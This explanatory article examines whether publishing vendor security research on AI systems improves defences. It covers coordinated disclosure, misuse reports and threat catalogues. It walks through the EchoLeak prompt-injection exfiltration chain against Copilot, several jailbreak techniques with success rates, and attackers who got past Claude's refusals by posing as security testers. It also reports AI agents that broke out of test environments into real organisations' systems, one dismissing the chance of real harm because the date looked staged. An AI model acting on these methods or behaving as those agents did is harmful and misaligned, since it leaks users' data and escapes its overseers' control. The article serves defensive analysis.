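# Vendor Security Research on AI Systems and Whether Publishing It Improves Defences

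## How a published finding can reach a defender

Vendor security research on AI systems is work that companies publish on how AI products fail under attack and how people misuse them. Most of it is threat research, which describes flaws, attack methods or attackers' conduct that defenders can act on. Some comes from companies that build AI products, and some from companies that sell protection for them. Attackers can read it too, which is the obvious drawback of publishing. For publication to make anyone safer, several people in turn have to act on the research.

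### Who takes part

An AI vendor builds or sells AI models or products based on them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 such companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, leaving out firms that only install a chatbot on their website. A security vendor sells protection, testing or threat information, and its research often supports its sales. For example, the findings listed in Mindgard's *Disclosures* also feed the AI security platform that the company sells. Microsoft is both kinds of vendor, since it sells AI assistants and tools that detect attacks on AI systems.

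These companies publish what they learn about real attackers as well as about flaws. A misuse report is an AI vendor's account of how people used its models for attacks, fraud or influence campaigns. Threat research may also include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an address or a file fingerprint, that defenders can search for in their own records.

Independent researchers, in universities or working alone, also find flaws, sometimes through bug bounties, which are programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports. Coordinators, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, carry reports between parties who may not know each other. In CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a finder discovers the weakness, a reporter notifies the vendor, the vendor maintains the product, a deployer applies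 the fix, and a coordinator helps them respond together. One organisation often plays several of these roles. A cloud provider, for example, can be both vendor and deployer. Many AI products run on the vendor's own servers, so the organisations that use them may have nothing to install.

### How an AI flaw differs from a bug in code

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security. Known vulnerabilities receive public numbers from the CVE programme, which the research organisation MITRE runs and the US cybersecurity agency CISA funds. "Flaw" is a wider term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a written or unwritten policy on an AI system's safety or security. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice has a flaw, even if nobody's files are at risk. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two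 common kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows it as an instruction.

With ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and run the attack again to check the fix. A model's output is probabilistic, however, so the same jailbreak may work on one try and fail on the next. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use to the vendor. A report of a simple way to get spam past the filter is more useful. The line between an expected mistake and a flaw falls somewhere between these two cases, and the finder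 and vendor may well disagree about where.

Repair is also less certain. The vendor may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose, and a retrained model that refuses the published wording of an attack may still comply with a paraphrase. Prompt injection is especially hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models don't distinguish between the two internally. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. People also disagree about whether to publish flaws that can't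 be fixed.

A vendor can change a hosted product overnight without any action by its users, which is about as fast as repair gets. However, outsiders cannot see which version they are using, and they can no longer reproduce the problem once it is fixed. Cloud companies used to keep quiet about such fixes when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft broke with that practice in June 2024, when it promised in Microsoft Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVE numbers for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services whether or not customers needed to act.

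### The chain from finding to protection

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, repair, public awareness and deployment of the fix. Judging whether publication improves defences also requires following what other vendors and attackers do afterwards.

1. **Discovery.** Someone finds that a product misbehaves and works out how to make it do so on purpose.
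2. **Private report.** The finder tells the vendor, directly or through a coordinator, and holds back publication until a fix or an agreed deadline. This practice is coordinated disclosure, and the private period is the embargo. The vendor checks the report and ranks it against others, if its disclosure policy accepts reports of that kind at all.
3. **Fix or mitigation.** The vendor removes the weakness or, failing that, makes it harder to exploit or limits the damage.
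4. **Publication.** The vendor issues an advisory, often with a CVE number, and the finder publishes a technical account.
5. **Uptake.** Other vendors check their own products, security vendors add detections, and users change settings or habits.
6. **Reuse by attackers.** Attackers copy the method and try it on the original product, in case the fix is partial, and on other products with the same weakness.

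Uptake and reuse begin on the same day, so much depends on who moves faster.

Uptake matters because an attack built against one model often succeeds on another. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) gives this as the main reason for sending reports to every affected party. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not by default pass AI flaw reports on, so the finder has to contact each affected vendor separately. A vendor the finder does not contact may first learn of its own weakness from a publication about another vendor's product.

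For the product in the report, hosting reverses the last two steps of CERT/CC's sequence. With installed software, public awareness comes before deployment because customers must hear about a patch to apply it. The vendor of a hosted assistant can deploy the fix before announcing it. Users are then protected before they read the announcement, so any further benefit of publication must come from something other than prompting them to patch.

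### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through this whole process. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and placing them in a language model's prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone could therefore get text into that prompt by emailing an employee. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security vendor Aim Security, spent about three months examining Copilot.

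*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an email attack that Aim built against Microsoft's Copilot. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which was enough to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. It repeated the instructions under several headings, such as a guide to leave of absence, so that many ordinary questions would lead Copilot to retrieve some part of it. The instructions were for Copilot to write the most sensitive information in its context into a web address on the attacker's server.

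Copilot removed external links from its answers, but it recognised only the usual link notation, and Aim used a variant that puts the address on a separate line. Aim then replaced the link with an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the victim no longer had to click anything, which is why the attack is called "zero-click". The browser would load images only from a list of approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams address on that list would fetch any page passed to it, and the data could leave that way.

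Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record. Goldman (2025), citing Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems around the flaw in May, and that Aim chose to wait for a complete repair. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that Microsoft completed the repair on its servers in May and that customers didn't need to do anything. The advisory and Aim's research came out on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for something like this, and attributed it partly to the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of problem to them.

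The fix seems to have addressed the route by which data leaked more than the model itself. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips the variant links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft (2025) lists, among its defences against prompt injection, fixed rules that block known routes for leaking data. Piao and colleagues describe a view that AI vulnerabilities are like any others, because a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. The fix lends that view some support, since much of the mechanism here was ordinary code that Microsoft could change. The model's tendency to obey text in an email is harder to remove. The *CVE-2025-32711* page by Tenable, another security vendor, links to a June 2026 news story about a one-click flaw in the same product.

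A rival vendor could use Aim's report to try the variant notations on its own assistant and check whether any approved domain would forward a request. Reddy and Gujral turned the case into design advice, such as marking external text as untrusted and limiting what an assistant may retrieve. Copilot's customers had less to work with, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. Aim ends the report by warning that other AI agents may share the weakness and then presenting the guardrails it sells. The warning is plausible, but Aim had a commercial interest in giving it and published no tests of other products alongside it.

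Attackers got sample instructions and the exact link formats. Tenable's page lists public code repositories connected with the flaw, including one with "Exploit" in its name and another presented as a tester for this type of leak. The names do not show who uses the repositories or for what purpose.

### Four things "improves defences" can mean

Researchers can, at least in principle, measure four kinds of improvement separately, but people often offer evidence of one as proof of another.

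The most direct route is for the vendor to fix the affected product. Testers can check the fix by running the attack again, preferably with variations, because a filter may catch only the published version. Aim held back its report on EchoLeak until Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability.

A published finding may also lead other vendors to fix the same flaw. To establish this, someone has to test products the report did not name, before and after it appeared. Google did respond to EchoLeak by name. The security vendor Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that the attack is "not applicable" because Gemini, its assistant, refuses to render external images. But if Google built that filter before June 2025, Aim deserves no credit for it. Checkmarx also demonstrated a zero-click leak in Microsoft Copilot Chat and wrote that Microsoft did not commit to fixing it because the company did not consider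 it a vulnerability. Even a vendor that has just fixed one product may not treat a leak in another as the same flaw.

Users may also change their practice. Microsoft now advises organisations to design systems on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed, and to give agents only the privileges they need. Measuring how many follow that advice would require surveys or configuration data. Where weaker vendors and ordinary users both improve, the security baseline rises, meaning the minimum level of protection across a sector.

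The ultimate goal is fewer successful attacks, but this is the hardest outcome to count. Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers, and CISA recorded no exploitation as of 14 June 2025, so the recorded number of successful attacks could not fall. The true number may be higher, because the attack instructed Copilot not to mention the malicious email and a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

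### What would have happened otherwise

Even a good measurement of these outcomes does not give the effect of publication. For that one needs a difference:

effect of publication = outcome with publication − outcome without it

Both terms refer to the same flaw over the same period. After publication, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so every study has to estimate that outcome from other evidence.

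Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a coordinated disclosure that "prevented harm". It may have, but the claim assumes that an attacker would have found and used the flaw if Aim had not reported it, and the record contains no evidence on that either way. The claim also concerns Aim's private report to Microsoft. Microsoft finished the repair in May and the public read about the flaw in June, so publication cannot have caused the fix. The prospect of publication might have, since a company that knows a report is coming has a reason to hurry. "Without publication" can therefore mean either that Aim told nobody or that Aim told Microsoft and Microsoft could count on silence.

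Other vendors' fixes are hard to trace to Aim's report because there were earlier warnings. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary on the report, Willison calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in "a dozen different products". A vendor that closed the image route in July 2025 could have been reacting to any of those earlier cases.

Secrecy also gains little time if someone else would have found the same flaw within weeks. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Red Hat engineer Lang (2026) argues that defenders should treat any vulnerability found with a language model as already publicly known, because the next person to ask a similar question will get a similar answer. If that is right, publication helps attackers less than it used to, and an embargo protects users for less time.

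Mindgard lists 156 vulnerabilities reported to 24 vendors, which accepted 132 and patched 98. Patches for about three-quarters of the accepted reports are decent evidence that vendors act on what they receive. The counts don't show how many of the 98 the vendors would have found on their own, or whether publication had any effect beyond that of the private reports.

Comparing published flaws with similar unpublished ones cannot reliably show whether publication improves defences, because finders do not choose at random what to publish. Aim, for example, published only after Microsoft had finished its repair. If most finders do the same, published flaws will have a better repair record than unpublished ones even if publication has no effect.

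## What security vendors and AI vendors publish

A company's published research on attacks depends on what the company can observe and what it gains from publishing. Security vendors can test products from outside or investigate break-ins at their customers. AI vendors can read what people ask their models to do, which hardly anyone else can. Both kinds of vendor usually sell something that the research makes seem more necessary.

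### Flaws in products and their components

The most familiar kind of publication describes a vulnerability in one product. Aim's June 2025 account of EchoLeak, for example, had enough detail for a reader to rebuild the attack, but no tests of rival assistants. Companies publish much less while they wait for a fix. Mindgard lists flaws under embargo by title only, but even a title can help an attacker. Joblib is a Python library that developers use to save models, and from the title "Joblib Model File Scanner Bypass via Compressed Files" an attacker learns which software to examine and that compression probably gets a harmful file past a scanner. Until the fix arrives, defenders can do little with this information beyond treating compressed model files from strangers with more suspicion.

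Some attackers read researchers' reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an extortionist who seemed to collect bug bounty submissions to scout particular targets. The attacker claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted.

The Joblib flaw also belongs to research on the AI supply chain, meaning the model files, plug-ins and connectors that companies take from elsewhere to build their products. Some model files can run code as soon as someone opens them, so a downloaded model can carry malware. Connectors link an application to outside models and data, and they often hold the keys to paid accounts. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, which then exposed its keys to several companies'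 models. The attackers tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. They hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed. Anthropic published network addresses that the attackers used but did not name the vendor. It advises companies to guard AI keys as carefully as any other production password.

Other research looks for attack techniques that work on many models. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, covers 17 chatbots and writing tools as they stood in November 2024. Testers tried eight known jailbreak techniques by hand, using five prompts per technique and trying each prompt five times. Every product was vulnerable to at least some of the techniques. Putting a harmful request in a story worked in 52% to 74% of attempts, depending on the goal. "Do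 anything now", an older technique that tells the model to play a character without restrictions, worked in less than 10% of attempts.

Unit 42 thinks vendors had probably trained their models against the older trick. That would support publication, but storytelling was also already public and still worked. Publicity may be necessary for this kind of repair, but it's clearly not enough. Unit 42 withheld the names of the products to avoid giving a false impression of particular providers, so customers could not tell whether their own chatbot was among the weak ones.

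### Paid feeds

Some companies sell the details they keep from the public. 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024 as a bug bounty programme for AI models, pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells access to a threat feed. A typical entry is *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "API System Instructions" Tactic*, which 0DIN published on 14 November 2025, almost eight months after the finder disclosed the jailbreak on 19 March.

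The public entry describes the attack, which imitates the instructions a developer would give a model and then supplies only a harmful keyword as the user's message. The entry also classifies the technique and gives test scores of 73 for DeepSeek V3, 64 for Grok 2 and 41 for GPT-4o. Paying customers receive the full prompts, variations on them and signatures for detecting the attack, and can also get information early.

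Selling the details funds the research and keeps working prompts away from casual attackers. A determined attacker could probably still reconstruct similar prompts from the public description by trial and error, and a small company that cannot afford the feed would have to do the same to test its own chatbot. Paid feeds may therefore protect large customers well but do little to improve security in general.

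### Misuse reports

AI vendors' misuse reports draw on the vendors' own records of what users asked for, and they vary in form. OpenAI's October 2025 report described, among other things, attackers who used its models to draft basic software for controlling infected computers. The report matched their behaviour to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. In 2026, Google published a tracker on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI vendors object to distillation when competitors do it covertly.

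Each company sees only how its own models are used, while attackers may use models from several companies. When Anthropic broke up a network of fraudulent dating apps, it found that the network also used other companies' models for part of the work, and it passed its findings to those companies.

### Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report

The most disputed misuse report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025. It describes suspicious activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs, in mid-September, and attributes the activity to GTG-1002, the company's label for a group working for the Chinese state. The group attacked about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.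 Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation while it banned accounts and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It believed this was the first documented large cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention.

The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The framework connected Claude to ordinary tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers got around this by claiming to be security firms testing their clients' defences, and each job looked legitimate on its own.

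A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, searched for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. In one example, this took Claude one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude next collected passwords and tested where they worked. In another example, it spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by their value to a spy, while a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take.

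Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace and pattern of the requests but published no calculation. The figure also seems to exclude the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, so the saving in labour was large even if "autonomous" overstated Claude's independence.

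Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. A day after publishing its summary of the case, Anthropic corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic's report on the attack contained no indicators of compromise, so other organisations could not check whether the same group had attacked them, as Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted prompts, code samples and failures that defenders could learn from. The Stack's *Backlash over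 Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed to a better example from the previous month, when the security vendor Volexity published indicators along with its account of another group that used language models and was believed to have links to China.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers the complaint, since some of those firms may be able to search on behalf of many customers, but organisations without such an agreement still had no indicators to search for.

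The research firm Forrester partly defended Anthropic. Its *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* argues that only model providers can see this kind of activity, so security teams that dismiss their reports as hype create blind spots for themselves. It also argues that people should not hold AI vendors to the standards of the best security vendors. Forrester concedes that the reports are marketing, but thinks they contain evidence nobody else could have supplied.

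Forrester is mostly right about visibility. Volexity, which saw the campaigns from the targets' side, had to infer the use of a language model from the campaigns' nonsensical decisions, tempo and variety, and it warned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Anthropic could read the requests. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusions without seeing those requests, which is a reason to publish more of the evidence. The difference in visibility also does not explain the missing indicators, which Anthropic had but chose to share only in private.

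Some critics doubted Anthropic's account. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that the hackers wanted publicity. In support of the attribution, Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would suit a Chinese state campaign, and activity that kept to office hours with weekends off. He said that some of the evidence had to stay private, so outsiders largely have to trust Anthropic on the attribution.

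Anthropic published more detail in June 2026, almost seven months after its first report. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) revealed that the group had run Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and had used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue. Several attackers whom Anthropic rated as low-risk had used more techniques, which supported the first report's claim that the novelty lay in how the group chained ordinary steps together. The paper also gave defenders technique numbers to look up.

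By its September 2026 report, Anthropic was publishing indicators of compromise for some cases, including internet addresses, domain names and the identifiers of malicious mobile apps. The same report describes a group, which Anthropic connects with Russian espionage, that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. If many attackers can do this, a published file fingerprint may be out of date within hours, although network addresses and descriptions of behaviour should last somewhat longer.

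### What misuse reports cannot count

The June 2026 study comes closest to providing statistics on misuse of Claude. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used the model to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

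The last figure may reflect growth in dangerous misuse, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail to classify. Anthropic also devised the score itself, which adds up an attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. It does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

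The September report has an even stronger selection effect, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases. Defenders can learn from such reports that an attack is possible and how it works, but not how common it is.

### Break-ins by the vendors' own agents

In July 2026 AI vendors began to report attacks that their models had carried out without being told to. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

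Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes incidents during hacking tests of Anthropic's models run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. In four runs the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company that owned it, reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package to the public index of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

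Anthropic gave an unusually full account of why the safeguards failed, including the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 had considered that publishing the package might be a real attack but rejected the idea, partly because the date, 2026, looked staged. Anthropic did not name the three victims. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of them had not noticed anything.

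OpenAI's disclosure is good evidence that publication can change what another vendor does. It prompted Anthropic to start looking, and Anthropic found break-ins dating as far back as April. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. Allen concluded that nobody knows how widespread such incidents are, since Anthropic found its own only by searching. Companies also choose when to disclose incidents. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that used a German wiki as a message board.

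### Data from customers and decoys

Security vendors also publish data on attacks against their customers, and some run decoy systems to attract attackers and record what they do. These sources show real attacks, including those by attackers who never use a commercial AI model. But they cover only attacks on the vendor's own customers or decoys, and they rarely show whether an AI model wrote the malware.

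Summaries of this data can mislead. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* cites a 2026 report by the security vendor CrowdStrike as finding that attackers target 88% of known flaws within two days. That would leave defenders very little time after publication, but attackers never exploit most published vulnerabilities, so the percentage presumably applies only to the ones they do. The distinction matters to a company deciding how fast to patch.

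### How commercial motives shape the research

Security vendors tend to study problems that their products address. Unit 42 followed its jailbreak findings with a pitch for Palo Alto's products, and 0DIN turns the jailbreaks it buys into a scanner with more than 400 test attacks. The flaws they report can be real. The bias is more in what vendors ignore, because old problems with dull remedies do little to sell products. Daniel Card, a security professional quoted by The Stack, complained that most organisations still can't get staff to choose decent passwords. Forrester also thinks the industry focuses too much on novel attacks that criminals seldom need.

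AI vendors have a different incentive, since reporting that they caught an attacker makes them look vigilant and their models look powerful. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, argues that such disclosures have strengthened Anthropic's reputation for openness, though she notes research suggesting that vague or repetitive ones can backfire. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. Meta published such models, so LeCun was not a neutral party.

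Commercial interest also affects what vendors count as misuse. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic treats distillation by Chinese competitors as a category of harm alongside fraud and biological misuse. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to a campaign by Alibaba, and says that another company, Zhipu, gave up on Anthropic's newest public model because the safeguards were too strong. Some of this matters to outsiders, such as customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, who would want to know that the companies had secretly forwarded their requests to Claude. But Anthropic is the main victim of distillation, and the story about Zhipu also advertises Anthropic's safeguards.

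The motive is a reason to check the claims, but it doesn't make the reports false. A company that only wanted to look good would hardly have revealed that people could get its model to carry out espionage by posing as security testers. How well anyone can check the claims depends on what the company has published.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

Outsiders could check the claims in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on ransomware, which is malware that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The paper came out of MIT's Sloan School of Management in April 2025, and two of its four authors worked at Safe Security, a security vendor. The team examined some 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed 80.83% of those in 2024 to attackers who used AI. They argued that AI now automated entire attacks and that defenders had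 to change their methods to keep up.

The figure counts every attack by a group that used AI, even if the group used a chatbot only to translate its ransom notes and carried out every break-in by hand. The paper's subtitle nevertheless called the attacks "AI-driven". By September the trade press had gone further, with Sivesind (2025) stating in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks.

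In October, Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups concerned, criticised the paper for labelling almost all of them as AI users without evidence, even including Emotet, malware that had been inactive for years. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, found that none of the CISA advisories the paper cited in support mentioned AI. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, it also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title that kept the broader point about AI in cyberattacks but dropped the 80% figure.

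Beaumont's own conclusion also went too far. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His reason was that incident response companies still find stolen passwords and unpatched equipment at the start of most incidents. That is good evidence about how attackers get in, but much weaker evidence about whether a model helped to write their malware, which is the most common use in Anthropic's data. Still, the burden of proof lay with the authors, and they had not met it. Critics could establish this within days because the paper named its groups and sources, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could check the figure of 80% to 90% for the espionage campaign in the same way.

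### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded that year by former staff of the US government's cost-cutting agency DOGE, reported through Anthropic's bug bounty that it had entered the company's internal systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral's AI agents got in through flaws in business software from other suppliers. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

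Cathedral presented this as a warning to every company in America, saying that if ordinary office software could expose one of the most advanced AI developers, it could expose anyone. It said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. In his view, they revealed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with its software suppliers.

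Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said the agents had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems containing contact details for some customers and partners, but had not reached source code, model weights or conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and it cut off access the same day. Inc. Russia, retelling a Washington Post story, adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

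The two companies agree on most of what happened, but each chose the description that suited it. Cathedral's "under 12 hours" counts the agents' working time and leaves out several days in which its researchers had tried and failed to break in directly. Anthropic's "limited set" of systems included chat messages about its most advanced models. Cathedral had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, and a frightening result would help it win more. Anthropic had a reason to play the incident down. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that the news broke only hours after the company filed to sell shares to the public.

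The accusation about undisclosed activity is harder for outsiders to judge because neither company has published the access records it depends on. The repair is better documented. Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the vulnerabilities. Cathedral also notified the suppliers but withheld their names for security reasons, so other companies that use the same software cannot tell from the public account whether they were exposed.

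## How defenders use published threat research

A published attack changes defences only after someone turns the account of it into a patch, a detection rule, a test or a purchasing decision. These uses need different details. Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report, for example, described a striking case for executives to discuss but included no indicators that analysts could search for.

### Patching

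To patch a product, customers need to know which versions have the flaw and where to get the fix. The vendor needs more detail, especially the steps to reproduce the flaw. Aim's private report on EchoLeak gave Microsoft those steps, and customers did not need to install anything.

Published research should matter more for patching where organisations run AI software themselves, such as the libraries that load model files. Security teams usually face more published vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so they also want to know which ones attackers are using, which they can't learn from a severity score alone. SANS Institute, a company that trains security staff, surveyed 67 security chiefs and found that 79% gave priority to information about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively targeting (*91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence*, 2026).

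### Detection rules

A detection rule specifies what monitoring software should look for in a company's traffic or records. The simplest rules match indicators of compromise, so a report only has to list those indicators in a machine-readable form. Rules that describe behaviour last longer, but to write one an analyst needs to know what the attacker did, in what order, and which records would show it. To detect an attack like EchoLeak, a company that keeps Copilot's answers could search them for image addresses with long strings of data attached, which would work even if the attacker reworded the email.

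The ATT&CK catalogue now includes attacks that used AI. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October edition added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and new techniques that involve AI. For corporate systems, the catalogue also contains 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, which describe what to look for on particular platforms. Defenders can also write detection rules from Anthropic's published indicators and 0DIN's paid signatures. None of these publishers has reported how many attacks the resulting rules have caught.

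### Tests for red teams

A red team attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses before someone else does. To reuse a published attack on an AI system, the team needs the prompt or a close equivalent, the tools and data the system had access to, and a definition of success. It also needs to know how often the attack worked. If a jailbreak succeeds once in twenty tries, a tester who runs it twice will probably conclude that the system is safe.

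MITRE has turned prompt injection into tests of this kind. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe scripts that attack an organisation's chatbot and let the tester choose the underlying model. In May 2026 MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers.

Forrester recommends that companies test themselves against the prompt injections and misuse of agents that AI vendors describe in their reports. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), based on a survey of 536 security and IT professionals, found that 30% carried out security assessments and penetration tests of AI as part of their governance work. The survey did not establish whether they took their tests from published research. It also found that 61% use AI in red team work, but this refers to AI as a tool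 for the testers and doesn't show that anyone tested an AI system.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE maintains ATLAS, which is modelled on ATT&CK and catalogues attacks on AI systems. It lists attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve), the techniques they use, case studies and possible mitigations. A shared name for a technique lets defenders see when two vendors are describing the same attack. A security team can also use the list to check which techniques it would notice.

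To enter MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, a finding must apply to more than one product and have some evidence that it works. Zenity, a security vendor that specialises in AI agents, studied how attackers could use an agent's own tools against its owner. For example, an agent with access to email and customer records could leak data by sending a message or updating a record. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) credits Zenity with helping to develop the agent techniques added to ATLAS in autumn 2025, and the company contributed again to the first update of 2026 (Zenity, 2026). This shows that a security vendor's research can reach a public catalogue, which its competitors and their customers can use for free.

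ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter report that one project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase added or revised more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and contributed more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases and began writing rapid reports on major incidents.

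A small security team can't prepare for every attack that has worked in a laboratory, so a longer list is not necessarily more useful. MITRE therefore labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible", for instance, means that the technique has been shown to work in a research or academic setting. Users can filter by these labels and start with the techniques that have stronger evidence.

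### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes shorter lists for developers and security teams, each ranking ten risks. One list covers applications built on language models, and a second, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), covers agents. A security vendor says in OODA Loop's *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* that the agent list cites two of its discoveries. Vendors evidently value these citations as advertising, which gives them a reason to publish findings that OWASP can use.

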